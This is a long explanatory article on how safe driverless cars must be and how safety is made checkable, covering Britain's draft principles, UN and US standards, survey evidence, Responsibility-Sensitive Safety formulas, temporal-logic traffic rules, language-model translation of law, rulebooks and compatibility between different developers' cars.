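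The government published its draft on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which has the same title as the summary of earlier evidence. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act allows a higher one. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in a way regulators could measure. It also expected a higher standard to go beyond the international rules and delay the cars' safety benefits.

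In shortened form, the ten draft principles ask a driverless car to:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road use;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone;
7. interact safely with all road users, especially vulnerable ones;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
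9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. suit the territory where it operates.

Most of these describe behaviour. The department reasoned that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the cars together will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will improve. This is less certain for software than for people, because a person who passes many ordinary tests usually also knows what to do in a strange situation. According to the Department for Transport's summary, some respondents pointed out that driverless cars vary less than people do, so they might be consistently wrong in certain situations. The taxi in the example might pass a hundred tests with parked cars and hazards in plain view, but still drive past every ice-cream van at 30 miles an hour.

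The tenth principle may be more demanding than it sounds, because it calls for comparisons with British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, on similar roads. Excluding drunk and distracted drivers lowers the human crash rate that a car has to match, and using British drivers lowers it further. The Law Commissions noted that some American states and EU countries had more than four times Britain's rate of road deaths, so a car that is much safer than drivers in one of those places might not be safer than drivers in Britain.

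### Why the draft contains no number

A respondent to the government's call for evidence and a participant in its public workshops had suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance close to that of a chosen share of the safest drivers. The Department for Transport gave three reasons for not including a numerical target.

One objection was that a regulator would need to see a large amount of driving. Britain has no large driverless fleet, and its trials are too small to show with statistical confidence whether a car has met a target. The department also had trouble choosing a benchmark, because crash rates vary between types of road, many minor collisions go unrecorded, and some police forces have had problems collecting data. The last objection was that collisions happen after a car is on the road, while the transport secretary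 has to decide beforehand.

These are good reasons not to make a number the test for letting a car onto the road, but weaker reasons for having no number at all. The Law Commissions had already accepted that regulators could barely measure safety in advance, and expected the standard to matter mainly once cars were in use. The Act requires the transport secretary to report every year on how well the cars perform. Without some figure, even a provisional one, it is hard to see how that report could establish whether the roads are safer than they would have been without the cars.

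### What the public made of "careful and competent"

To find out how people understood the proposed standard, the government commissioned six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes what the 84 participants said and how they answered surveys before and after. The share of respondents who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for driverless cars rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, whose share fell from 45% to 17%.

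The rise reflects how the standard was explained as well as the standard itself. Organisers showed participants a chart that placed careful and competent driving well above average driving, and people accepted the benchmark only when they understood it that way. Even then they disagreed about how high it was. One participant wanted cars to beat the top 5% of drivers, while another thought that half of all drivers were already careful and competent. By the end of the day, a driver in Stirling was convinced that the phrase was "too vague and subjective to be a reliable benchmark".

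When the groups discussed road incidents, many people assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. This is a problem for the government, which considers it unrealistic to expect no collisions. People who think "careful and competent" means that driverless cars will not crash may feel misled after the first serious injury, even if the fleet is meeting the standard.

Survey respondents also chose the evidence of safety they would trust most. Of the 84 who answered, 35 chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world outcomes such as injury figures. Only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver, although the legal standard is based on that comparison. The sample was small and did not represent the country, so the percentages are a better guide to how participants' opinions changed than to public opinion in Britain.

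### Since the consultation closed

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The next day, the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), in which it supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) followed in October. It sets out criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services in London, including road danger, congestion, accessibility and how the cars deal with emergency services.

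The government does not appear to have published a response to the consultation by early December. When the consultation opened, the transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that, subject to the outcome, the final principles would come before it in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The level of safety in the draft remains a proposal until Parliament approves a version.

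### The UN standard and the American one

A United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS) on 24 June 2026. The draft that the Department for Transport quoted a week earlier requires the safety of an ADS to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". UNECE, the UN body that hosts the forum, lists the final changes in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). They concern numbering, layout, fallback requirements and data recording, and do not change the required level of safety.

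The UN sentence doesn't specify which human driver a manufacturer should have in mind, so two companies could satisfy it with quite different imaginary drivers. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it had determined and applied the standard, taking account of national differences. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer could compare its car with a reference driver or show that the car behaves in the right ways. The Dutch vehicle authority, working on rules for lane-keeping systems, has considered defining the driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which is a stricter definition than many people would expect.

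The UN rules combine this comparison with another test. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary of the January draft, an ADS must also be free from unreasonable safety risk. The two tests can give different results. If a car drives well but its software freezes once in a million trips, it might still compare well with a good human driver, because human drivers can also fail suddenly, for example by having a heart attack. A regulator could nevertheless find the risk unreasonable if the manufacturer knew how to prevent the freeze and didn't.

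American law also uses the test of unreasonable risk, but doesn't compare the car with a human driver. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 defines vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal standards, and the government can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. In 1977 a federal appeals court treated a carburettor fault that could set some General Motors cars on fire as an unreasonable risk, although the company argued that the fault had injured very few people.

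A good average safety record therefore does not excuse a specific flaw in a driverless car. An American regulator could order a recall of the imaginary taxi because it does not slow down near ice-cream vans, even if the fleet as a whole had half the crash rate of human drivers. The test also gives engineers little to aim for in advance, since regulators and courts usually judge what is "unreasonable" after something has gone wrong. This may be changing. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road.

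### The argument for cars that are only slightly safer

A strict standard can lead to more deaths if it keeps safer cars off the road. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report for the American research institute RAND. They compared releasing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average American driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modelled many possible futures, which differed in how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the software improved. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

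An invented example shows how releasing driverless cars early could save lives. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars take over one-fifth of all driving from people, which accounts for 8,000 of those deaths. If the cars are 10% safer than human drivers, they prevent 800 deaths a year, so waiting ten years for better cars means 8,000 more deaths. Waiting leads to even more deaths if software improves faster when more cars are on the road, because early release then also makes the cars 90% safer sooner, at which point they prevent 7,200 deaths a year.

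The conclusion depends on early release not provoking a backlash. In the same example, suppose deaths caused by the early cars led voters to ban them, and the ban delayed the much safer cars by just over a year. At 7,200 deaths a year, that delay would cancel the whole gain from starting ten years early. Developers might also have less reason to improve a car they were already allowed to sell. A standard that rises over time, like Reimer's, would at least give them a reason to keep improving it.

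It is very hard to distinguish a car that is 10% safer than the average driver from one that is 10% more dangerous until it has driven an enormous distance. A regulator who tried to admit cars that were 10% safer would therefore sometimes admit cars that were worse than human drivers. Requiring a large margin would make this mistake less often. The choice of threshold therefore depends partly on how accurately safety can be measured before release, whereas the RAND argument assumes that a car's safety is already known.

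### What people demand

Surveys suggest that many people want far more than a 10% improvement. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Respondents tolerated driverless cars that were about four to five times as safe as human drivers. For half of them to find the risk broadly acceptable, the cars had to be about a hundred times as safe as traffic was then.

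Driverless Futures?, a British research project, made a similar claim to the Law Commissions and compared these expectations with the safety of rail and air travel. People tend to accept less risk when it is unfamiliar or someone else controls it. Pedestrians, like Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, have not agreed to the risk.

How much weight such surveys deserve is debatable. Few people have a settled view on whether a car should be four or a hundred times as safe as a human, and the British workshops showed how far an afternoon of discussion can change opinions. People also accept average human drivers every time they board a bus or cross a street. But stated preferences give some warning of how the public might react to a crash. On 27 June 2026 a Waymo taxi collided with a motorbike on the Old Kent Road in London while trying to turn right out of a queue of traffic. A photograph of the scene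 spread online, and many people took it as proof that driverless cars were dangerous (O'Malley, 2026). A photograph of one collision does not show who was at fault or how often such collisions happen.

People disagree less about some basic limits. Reed Mobility surveyed more than 2,000 people about a self-driving bus service for the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, a British transport charity. The survey found broad support for the ideas that driverless vehicles should improve road safety and should not take risks to save time or money.

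### Who gains and who loses

An improvement in the average can leave some people in more danger. In London in 2019, 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were among the dead and seriously injured, compared with 575 people in cars, according to figures that Transport for London gave the Law Commissions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that driverless cars cut casualties inside cars by 90% but increased those outside by 10%:

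change = (3,147 × 10%) − (575 × 90%) ≈ 315 − 518 = −203

Total casualties would fall by about 5%, so the cars would have a positive risk balance and meet the lowest margin proposed to the Law Commissions. But about 315 more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists would be killed or badly hurt each year, most of whom would never have used the cars.

The Law Commissions expected the British standard to prevent this, and wrote that existing groups should not face greater risks than they do now. The Department for Transport agreed that improving overall safety should not make any group less safe. But under its sixth draft principle, cars would only have to avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group", which seems to allow a proportionate increase. In the London example, a company could argue that a 10% increase in risk for pedestrians was proportionate to a 90% reduction for passengers.

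Even a rule that no group may become worse off would not settle every dispute about fairness. If casualties fell by 90% inside cars and by 2% outside them, everyone would be safer, but most of the benefit would go to people who could afford the ride. *Driverless Futures?* warned that the public might reasonably object to this. One reply is that delaying the cars until the gains were equal would leave pedestrians with more casualties in the meantime.

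Regulators could check the narrower rule by publishing injury rates separately for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and passengers. The Law Commissions also suggested separate measures for disabled road users, whom public authorities have a legal duty to consider. Risk is harder to measure for small groups, because a fleet might drive for years before encountering enough wheelchair users for anyone to tell whether it was putting them at greater risk.

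## Turning "drive safely" into rules that can be checked

Under Britain's draft safety principles, a driverless car should respond to hazards and interact safely with other road users, but the principles contain no distances, speeds or times. Suppose one company's cars stay 15 metres behind the vehicle ahead at 72 km/h, and another's stay 60 metres behind. Both companies claim their cars follow safely, and even an inspector with a perfect recording of every journey could not tell who was right.

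To make "drive safely" testable, someone has to choose what to measure, which values are acceptable and when the requirement applies. The resulting rule might be "at 72 km/h, stay at least 40 metres behind the vehicle ahead, except in the three seconds after it cuts in". A computer can check a recorded drive against that rule, or a manoeuvre the car is still planning. But because the limit is exact, a car that stays 39.9 metres behind breaks the rule, even though no court would call its driving careless.

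Some engineers derive checkable rules for safe driving from the physics of braking. Others translate traffic law into formal logic, or rank the rules to determine which one a car should break when it cannot follow them all.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of formulas is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the Israeli driving-technology company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) started from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They aimed for a car that never causes a crash and leaves room for other people's reasonable mistakes. They did not try to guarantee that the car would never be in a crash, since a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop another car from hitting it.

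RSS has five principles:

1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not force your way through just because you have right of way.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The first principle leads to a formula for the smallest safe gap between two cars in the same lane. In the worst case the rear car has to be ready for, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as engineers assume it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may be speeding up in the meantime, and then brakes less hard than the front car.

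While it responds, the rear car covers:

response distance = v × t + ½ × a × t²

Here v is its speed, t is its response time and a is the strongest acceleration it may use. By the end of that time its speed has risen to v + a × t. A car that brakes steadily needs a distance equal to its speed squared, divided by twice its rate of braking. If the rear car brakes at a rate of at least b, it therefore needs at most:

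braking distance = (v + a × t)² ÷ (2 × b)

The front car also moves forward as it stops. If its speed is u and its hardest braking is B, it covers at least u² ÷ (2 × B), which the rear car can subtract:

minimum gap = response distance + braking distance − u² ÷ (2 × B)

If the answer is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h). The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² while it responds, and then brakes at 4 m/s².

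| | Response time 0.5 s | Response time 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while responding | 10.3 m | 32.3 m |
| Braking distance of the rear car | 55.1 m | 66.1 m |
| Braking distance of the front car (subtracted) | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Minimum gap | 40.4 m | 73.4 m |

One extra second of response time adds 33 metres to the gap. The rear car travels 22 metres during that second and needs another 11 to stop because it starts braking from a higher speed.

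RSS also defines what a car must do when the gap becomes too small. The rear car may take its response time to react, then must brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off until the gap is safe. The proof that this prevents a crash starts from a safe gap. When the gap first becomes unsafe, the car still has just enough room to respond and stop, because the formula defines a safe gap that way. It therefore either stops in time or regains a safe gap, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

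A car in traffic can calculate an acceleration limit for each vehicle around it and obey the strictest one. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that the limits don't conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, a car between a tailgater and a braking lorry would have to accelerate and brake at once.

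*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that RSS consisted of equations of motion rather than statements in a logic, so nobody could formally derive the consequences of its rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since proved the following-distance rule with a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof.

### Who chooses the numbers

The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than the formula assumes. In the example with a half-second response, changing that one assumption changes the answer by up to 50 metres:

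| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 15.4 m |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| No limit | 65.4 m |

Without an assumed limit on how hard the front car can brake, the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still. If the limit is too low, the rear car can obey the rule and still crash. Suppose the limit is 8 m/s² and the rear car keeps a gap of 40.4 metres. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and the rear car brakes no harder than RSS requires, the rear car could hit the front car at about 23 km/h.

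In April 2022 the IEEE, an international association of engineers, published IEEE 2846-2022, a standard for assumptions of this kind (IEEE, 2022). It lists the aspects of other road users' behaviour that a safety model must consider in a set of common driving situations. The assumptions must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. When one car follows another, the main quantity is the hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. For a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, the list includes speed and acceleration in both directions and how quickly the person can turn.

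The standard does not set the values. According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), it leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers, including how the assumptions should vary with the operational design domain. Li and colleagues add that the standard contains no procedure for testing a car, does not specify how the car must behave, and does not guarantee that two conforming cars are safe with each other. IEEE's working group also excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard. The group published a guide to choosing and checking values, IEEE 3321-2024, and has since completed an amendment to the standard with the same exclusions.

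Measuring how people drive does not settle the values either. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applied the standard to almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen. In 328 cases where a car followed another vehicle, the hardest braking by the vehicle ahead was about 2 m/s², compared with 8 m/s² in the worked example. Presumably nobody made an emergency stop during the recording. With 2 m/s², the RSS formula gives a minimum gap of zero. The rear car would actually need about 1.5 metres. The formula is wrong here because it assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one.

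Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the result depends on the values, and argue that regulators should set them, with different values for wet or icy roads. Regulators cannot choose the values from data alone, because the choice is partly a judgement about what drivers may expect of one another. But once a regulator has published the values, anyone can see how cautious they are, whereas the phrase "sufficient distance" leaves this unclear.

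Too much caution also causes problems. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps the minimum gap at 72 km/h, a lane can carry about 1,590 cars an hour with a response time of 0.5 seconds, but only about 920 with a response time of 1.5 seconds. Human drivers also tend to move into large gaps, and each time they do, the driverless car has to drop back. If many cars do this, they could slow everyone behind them and might tempt other drivers into risky overtaking.

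The usual reply is that computers respond faster than people, so autonomous cars can follow more closely. RSS also lets a car drive assertively as long as it keeps to the formulas. Certad and colleagues describe a simulation study of different RSS values in which assertive driving achieved the best results within the safety limits. Still, road capacity and safety in the example depend on the same braking values, so a regulator cannot choose those values on safety grounds alone.

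### Traffic law in temporal logic

RSS covers only a small part of what drivers must do. Traffic law covers far more, but lawmakers wrote it for people. Section 4(1) of Germany's road traffic regulations requires drivers to keep "a sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, which means enough room to stop safely if it brakes without warning. The English translation is from *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020).

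To make such rules checkable, researchers often use temporal logic, a notation for statements about when things are true. It adds terms such as "always" and "at some earlier moment" to the "and", "not" and "if" of ordinary logic. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated rules for German motorways, drawing on the regulations, an international road-traffic convention, court decisions and lawyers' advice. With shorter names for its terms, their rule on safe distance is:

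G( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O≤3( cutting in ∧ P(¬cutting in) ) ⇒ safe distance )

| Symbol or term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | At every moment |
| same lane, in front | The other vehicle is in the car's lane, ahead of it |
| ∧ | And |
| ¬ | Not |
| O≤3 | At some moment in the last three seconds |
| cutting in | The other vehicle is partly in the car's lane and heading further into it |
| P | At the previous moment |
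| ⇒ | If what comes before is true, what comes after must be true |
| safe distance | The gap is larger than a formula requires |

The innermost part, "cutting in ∧ P(¬cutting in)", is true only at the moment a cut-in begins, when the other vehicle is cutting in but was not a moment before. The whole rule therefore requires the car to keep a safe distance whenever another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not begin to cut in during the last three seconds.

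Suppose a van starts to cut in and leaves a gap of 4 metres. For the next three seconds the "if" part of the rule is false, so the car cannot break this rule, even by speeding up towards the van. After that, it breaks the rule whenever the gap is too small. RSS is stricter here, because the car has to start braking as soon as its response time is over.

Several of the law's words have no exact counterpart in the formula. "As a rule", which also appears in section 4(1), lets a court excuse a driver for a reason nobody anticipated, whereas G allows only the exceptions written into it. The section's sentence on distance doesn't mention cutting in or three seconds. Maierhofer and colleagues added the exception for cutting in, and users can change the three seconds.

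"Sufficient" is even harder to define, because two reasonable translations of the same legal sentence can give very different distances. Maierhofer and colleagues calculate the safe distance much as RSS does, but assume that the car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 m/s², while the vehicle ahead brakes at 10.5 m/s². For two cars at 72 km/h, this gives a gap of about 7 metres. The gap in the RSS example was 40 metres at the same speed, mainly because the rear car in that example brakes only half as hard as the front one.

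Courts have sometimes supplied a number that a traffic rule leaves out. German drivers may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed, which courts have interpreted as at least 10 km/h faster for lorries. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for them too. They also had to define dense traffic, and chose eight or more other vehicles within 20 metres. They found that two of the rules contradict each other. Where a lane ends, drivers must let vehicles merge in turn, but vehicles on the main carriageway of a motorway have right of way, and the regulations do not make either rule an exception to the other.

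The law is vague because courts often have to judge a crash with little evidence and usually cannot establish a driver's exact distance afterwards. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that this reason is weaker for driverless cars, which record the traffic around them.

People often break the formal versions of these rules. Maierhofer and colleagues tested recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles and found that only 62.9% kept the safe distance throughout, and about 37% obeyed every rule tested. Esterle and colleagues found that roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. It is unclear from the recordings alone whether many people drive dangerously or the formulas are stricter than the law in practice. Either way, a car that follows the formal rules perfectly will drive differently from many of the people around it.

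### Language models as translators

Translating a country's traffic law by hand is slow and must be repeated whenever the law changes. Researchers have therefore tried using large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, describes TR2MTL, a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to translate German and international traffic rules into temporal logic.

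*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, could translate 20 rules about solid white lines, taken from German court decisions, into Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning. The model got 12 right when the researchers gave it worked examples and asked for a direct translation. It got 15 right when they asked it to identify who must do what, and then describe the scene on the road, before writing code.

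Some of GPT-4.1's mistakes were small but serious. In a direct translation, it turned a lane for traffic going straight *or* turning left into a lane for traffic doing both at once. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they cannot provide a number that the law does not contain. GPT-4.1 often translated "safe distance" as a condition called "safe distance", without giving a distance in metres. Prolog also has no built-in way to express time, so "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban.

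A car also has to know which rules apply where it is. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and used a small language model to match each one to the road situations it covered. With ordinary prompting, the model found about 96% of the correct matches, but only about 19% of the matches it proposed were correct. It often linked any provision that mentioned traffic lights to junctions and crosswalks, even if the provision wasn't about them. After the researchers trained it on a structured catalogue of road situations, about 76% of its proposed matches were correct, so an unchecked system would still apply many provisions in the wrong place.

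*SanDRA* (2025) uses a language model to propose driving decisions and a separate program to check them against formal rules, including Maierhofer and colleagues' rule on safe distance. The check is there because the language model could misinterpret traffic rules written into its instructions. Testers can use the same notation as these formal rules to describe hazardous situations. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses language models to draft such descriptions.

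### Ranking the rules

A driver who crosses a solid white line to avoid a child has broken a traffic rule for a good reason. A car that must always obey every rule on a list has no guidance when it can't obey them all. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), from the driverless-car developer nuTonomy, offered a solution.

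In a rulebook, each rule gives every possible outcome a score. Zero means the car kept the rule, and a higher score means a worse violation. The score for speeding might be the number of seconds above the limit. For hitting a person, Censi and colleagues suggest the energy of the impact on the body, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible. The rules are also ranked by importance. One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it scores worse on one rule, it scores better on a more important one.

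Imagine that a pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop. A solid line separates the car's lane from an empty oncoming lane, and a lorry is parked on the other side. The scores are invented:

| Rule, most important first | Brake in lane | Cross the line | Swerve into the lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hit people (impact speed, m/s) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Do not hit objects (impact speed, m/s) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
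| Do not cross a solid line (seconds across it) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Braking in lane scores worst on the most important rule, so the car rejects it. The car then rejects hitting the lorry because of the second rule, which leaves crossing the line. If a cyclist were coming the other way, crossing the line would also mean hitting a person, and the car might have to hit the lorry instead.

The order of the rules can make a crash worse as well as better. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a test car, one in each lane, when it was too late to stop. With all collisions ranked equally, the car's planning software planned to swerve into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. After the researchers ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others, the software planned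 to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed.

Someone who cares only about harm will prefer the swerve. But the car would then have collided with a driver who had done nothing wrong instead of one on the wrong side of the road, and other road users could no longer rely on it to stay in its lane. Censi and colleagues consider the ranking by fault equivalent to the idea behind RSS, so the same objection applies to RSS.

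Under a strict order of priority, the smallest improvement on the top rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. A car might therefore never overtake a cyclist, because overtaking always adds some risk of hitting the cyclist. Designers can avoid this by giving very small risks a score of zero. They can also give two rules equal rank and add their weighted scores, but then they have to decide how serious a violation of one rule is compared with a violation of the other.

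At the time, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the law in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They argued that the priorities for safety and liability should come from national or global regulations after public discussion, not from engineers alone.

### When the car is wrong about the road

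The formulas and rulebooks need accurate information about what is on the road. Suppose the front car in the RSS example is travelling at 15 metres a second, but the rear car's software measures its speed as 20. The software calculates a minimum gap of 40 metres when the car needs 51. Engineers can allow for such errors if they know how large they can be. If the measured speed may be wrong by 1 metre a second, for example, the car can assume the lower value and add about 2.4 metres to the gap. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) lists several extensions of RSS, including PURSS, which deals with uncertain perception.

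Until the last moments, Uber's software did not expect Elaine Herzberg to be in the car's path in Tempe, so a rule about keeping clear of anything in that path would not have applied to her. Adding a margin for measurement error to the rule would not have saved her.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose separate sensing systems, so that at least two can detect any object independently. If each of two independent systems misses a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours, both should miss one in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours. Testers could check each system without needing a billion hours of recorded driving. But a common-cause failure would defeat both systems. Heavy rain can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, and two neural networks may both fail to recognise a person in an unusual costume if neither has seen one in training.

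### Harm when nothing is broken

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that no standard covered bad decisions by a car whose parts all worked. ISO 21448, published in 2022 under the title *Safety of the intended functionality*, now covers such weaknesses in a car's design. For example, a car with a working camera might still mistake a picture of a cyclist on the back of a bus for a real cyclist and brake hard in fast traffic. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a test driver watching a phone instead of the road.

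ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe for the car and whether the developer knows about them:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car handles a cyclist in daylight, and tests confirm it | Low sun blinds the camera, and the developer knows it |
| Unknown | The car would handle a fallen kite, but nobody has tried | The car would misread a flooded road, and nobody has noticed |

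The developer's job is to make both groups of unsafe scenarios as small as possible. For a known unsafe scenario, it can change the software, add a sensor that low sun does not affect, or remove the scenario from the operational design domain by keeping the cars off the road at that time of day. It then retests the car to confirm that the change worked.

A developer cannot write a test for a scenario it has not thought of, so it has to look for these unknown scenarios. It can drive on many kinds of road, combine events at random in a simulator and study other companies' crashes. Once it finds a scenario, it can deal with it. A scenario that is unknown to the developer may be familiar to everyone else. Uber's design, for example, did not allow for people crossing roads outside crosswalks.

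The search never ends, so the developer has to judge when the remaining risk is low enough. One statistical method, known as Good–Turing estimation, uses the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once. Suppose test cars have recorded 10,000 unusual encounters, and 40 of them were the only one of their kind:

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4%

This is an estimate of how often the cars will meet something new, not of how dangerous it will be. It also applies only to the conditions in which the cars recorded the encounters. If the company tested in a city without snow and then expands to one with long winters, the 0.4% no longer applies.

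## Why cars that are safe alone can be unsafe together

Whether a car is safe depends on the cars around it. The RSS formula, for instance, depends on both how the car ahead brakes and how the car behind responds, and testing either car alone measures only one of these. A developer can find more unknown scenarios by driving its own cars further, but other companies' cars are harder to account for because their software is confidential and can change overnight.

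Testing every combination of companies' cars isn't practical. The 26 companies with test permits in California make 325 possible pairs and 2,600 possible groups of three, and each company would have to repeat all the tests involving its car whenever it updated its software. A regulator also can't simply approve every driving style that works when everyone uses it. Driving on the left and driving on the right both qualify, but a car that keeps left and a car that keeps right will meet head-on.

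### Testing against a common reference

Li and colleagues propose that a regulator publish a few reference designs, which they call the seed. Each developer would test its car against the seed without seeing other developers' designs. They call a set of designs compatible if any combination of them, including several copies of the same one, can share the road without an unacceptable outcome such as a collision. The seed must be compatible. One might hope that cars each compatible with the seed would also be compatible with one another.

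An example with points on a flat surface shows how cars that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Points are safe together if no two are more than a fixed distance apart. The places that are safe with a single seed point form a disc around it. Two developers can each choose a point that is safe with the seed, but if they choose opposite edges of the disc, their points will be twice the permitted distance apart.

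Li and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. A design is future-proof if adding it to any compatible set that contains the seed leaves the set compatible. If the seed is a single point, only that point is future-proof, because for any other choice, somebody could pick a point on the far side of the disc.

The effect of adding seed points is easier to follow along a single line. Here the permitted distance is 10 metres:

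| Seed points | Safe with the whole seed | Future-proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −10 m to 10 m | 0 m only |
| 0 m and 6 m | −4 m to 10 m | 0 m to 6 m |
| 0 m and 10 m | 0 m to 10 m | 0 m to 10 m |

When the seed is 0 and 6, another developer might pick any point from −4 to 10. Only the points from 0 to 6 are within 10 metres of every point in that range.

As the seed grows, fewer points are safe with it. More points are future-proof, however, because each extra seed point restricts what other developers may do, so a new design has to be safe with fewer possible designs from them. Li and colleagues prove that, in multi-agent systems in general, enlarging the seed never makes a future-proof design lose that status.

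They also prove when the simple test against the seed is enough. A compatible set is maximal if adding any other design would make it incompatible. For example, all the cars that can safely share a road with left-hand traffic might form one maximal set, and all those that suit right-hand traffic another. The designs compatible with the seed are all compatible with one another if and only if exactly one maximal set contains the seed.

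To see why, take any design that is compatible with the seed and keep adding compatible designs until no more fit. The result is a maximal set, so every design that passes the simple test belongs to at least one such set. If there is only one, all these designs belong to it and are compatible with each other. If there are two, each contains a design that is incompatible with some design in the other, and all of these designs pass the simple test. For example, a seed of only parked cars would be compatible with both left-hand and right-hand traffic.

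### A chain of braking cars

Li and colleagues apply the theory to cars following one another in a single lane, at the same speed and with equal gaps. The car designs differ only in how quickly they react and how hard they brake. The car in front makes an emergency stop, and a simulator records whether any car hits the one ahead.

In this invented example, all the cars travel at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) with gaps of 20 metres, and each reacts in half a second. Each following car has to stop within the gap plus the braking distance of the car ahead.

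| Car | Braking rate | Distance it needs to stop | Room it leaves the car behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed car | 6 m/s² | 43.3 m | 53.3 m |
| Sharp braker | 8 m/s² | 35 m | 45 m |
| Gentle braker | 5 m/s² | 50 m | 60 m |

The sharp braker and the gentle braker are each compatible with the seed car, whichever goes in front. But if the gentle braker follows the sharp one, it needs 50 metres to stop and has only 45, so it hits the sharp braker at about 25 km/h.

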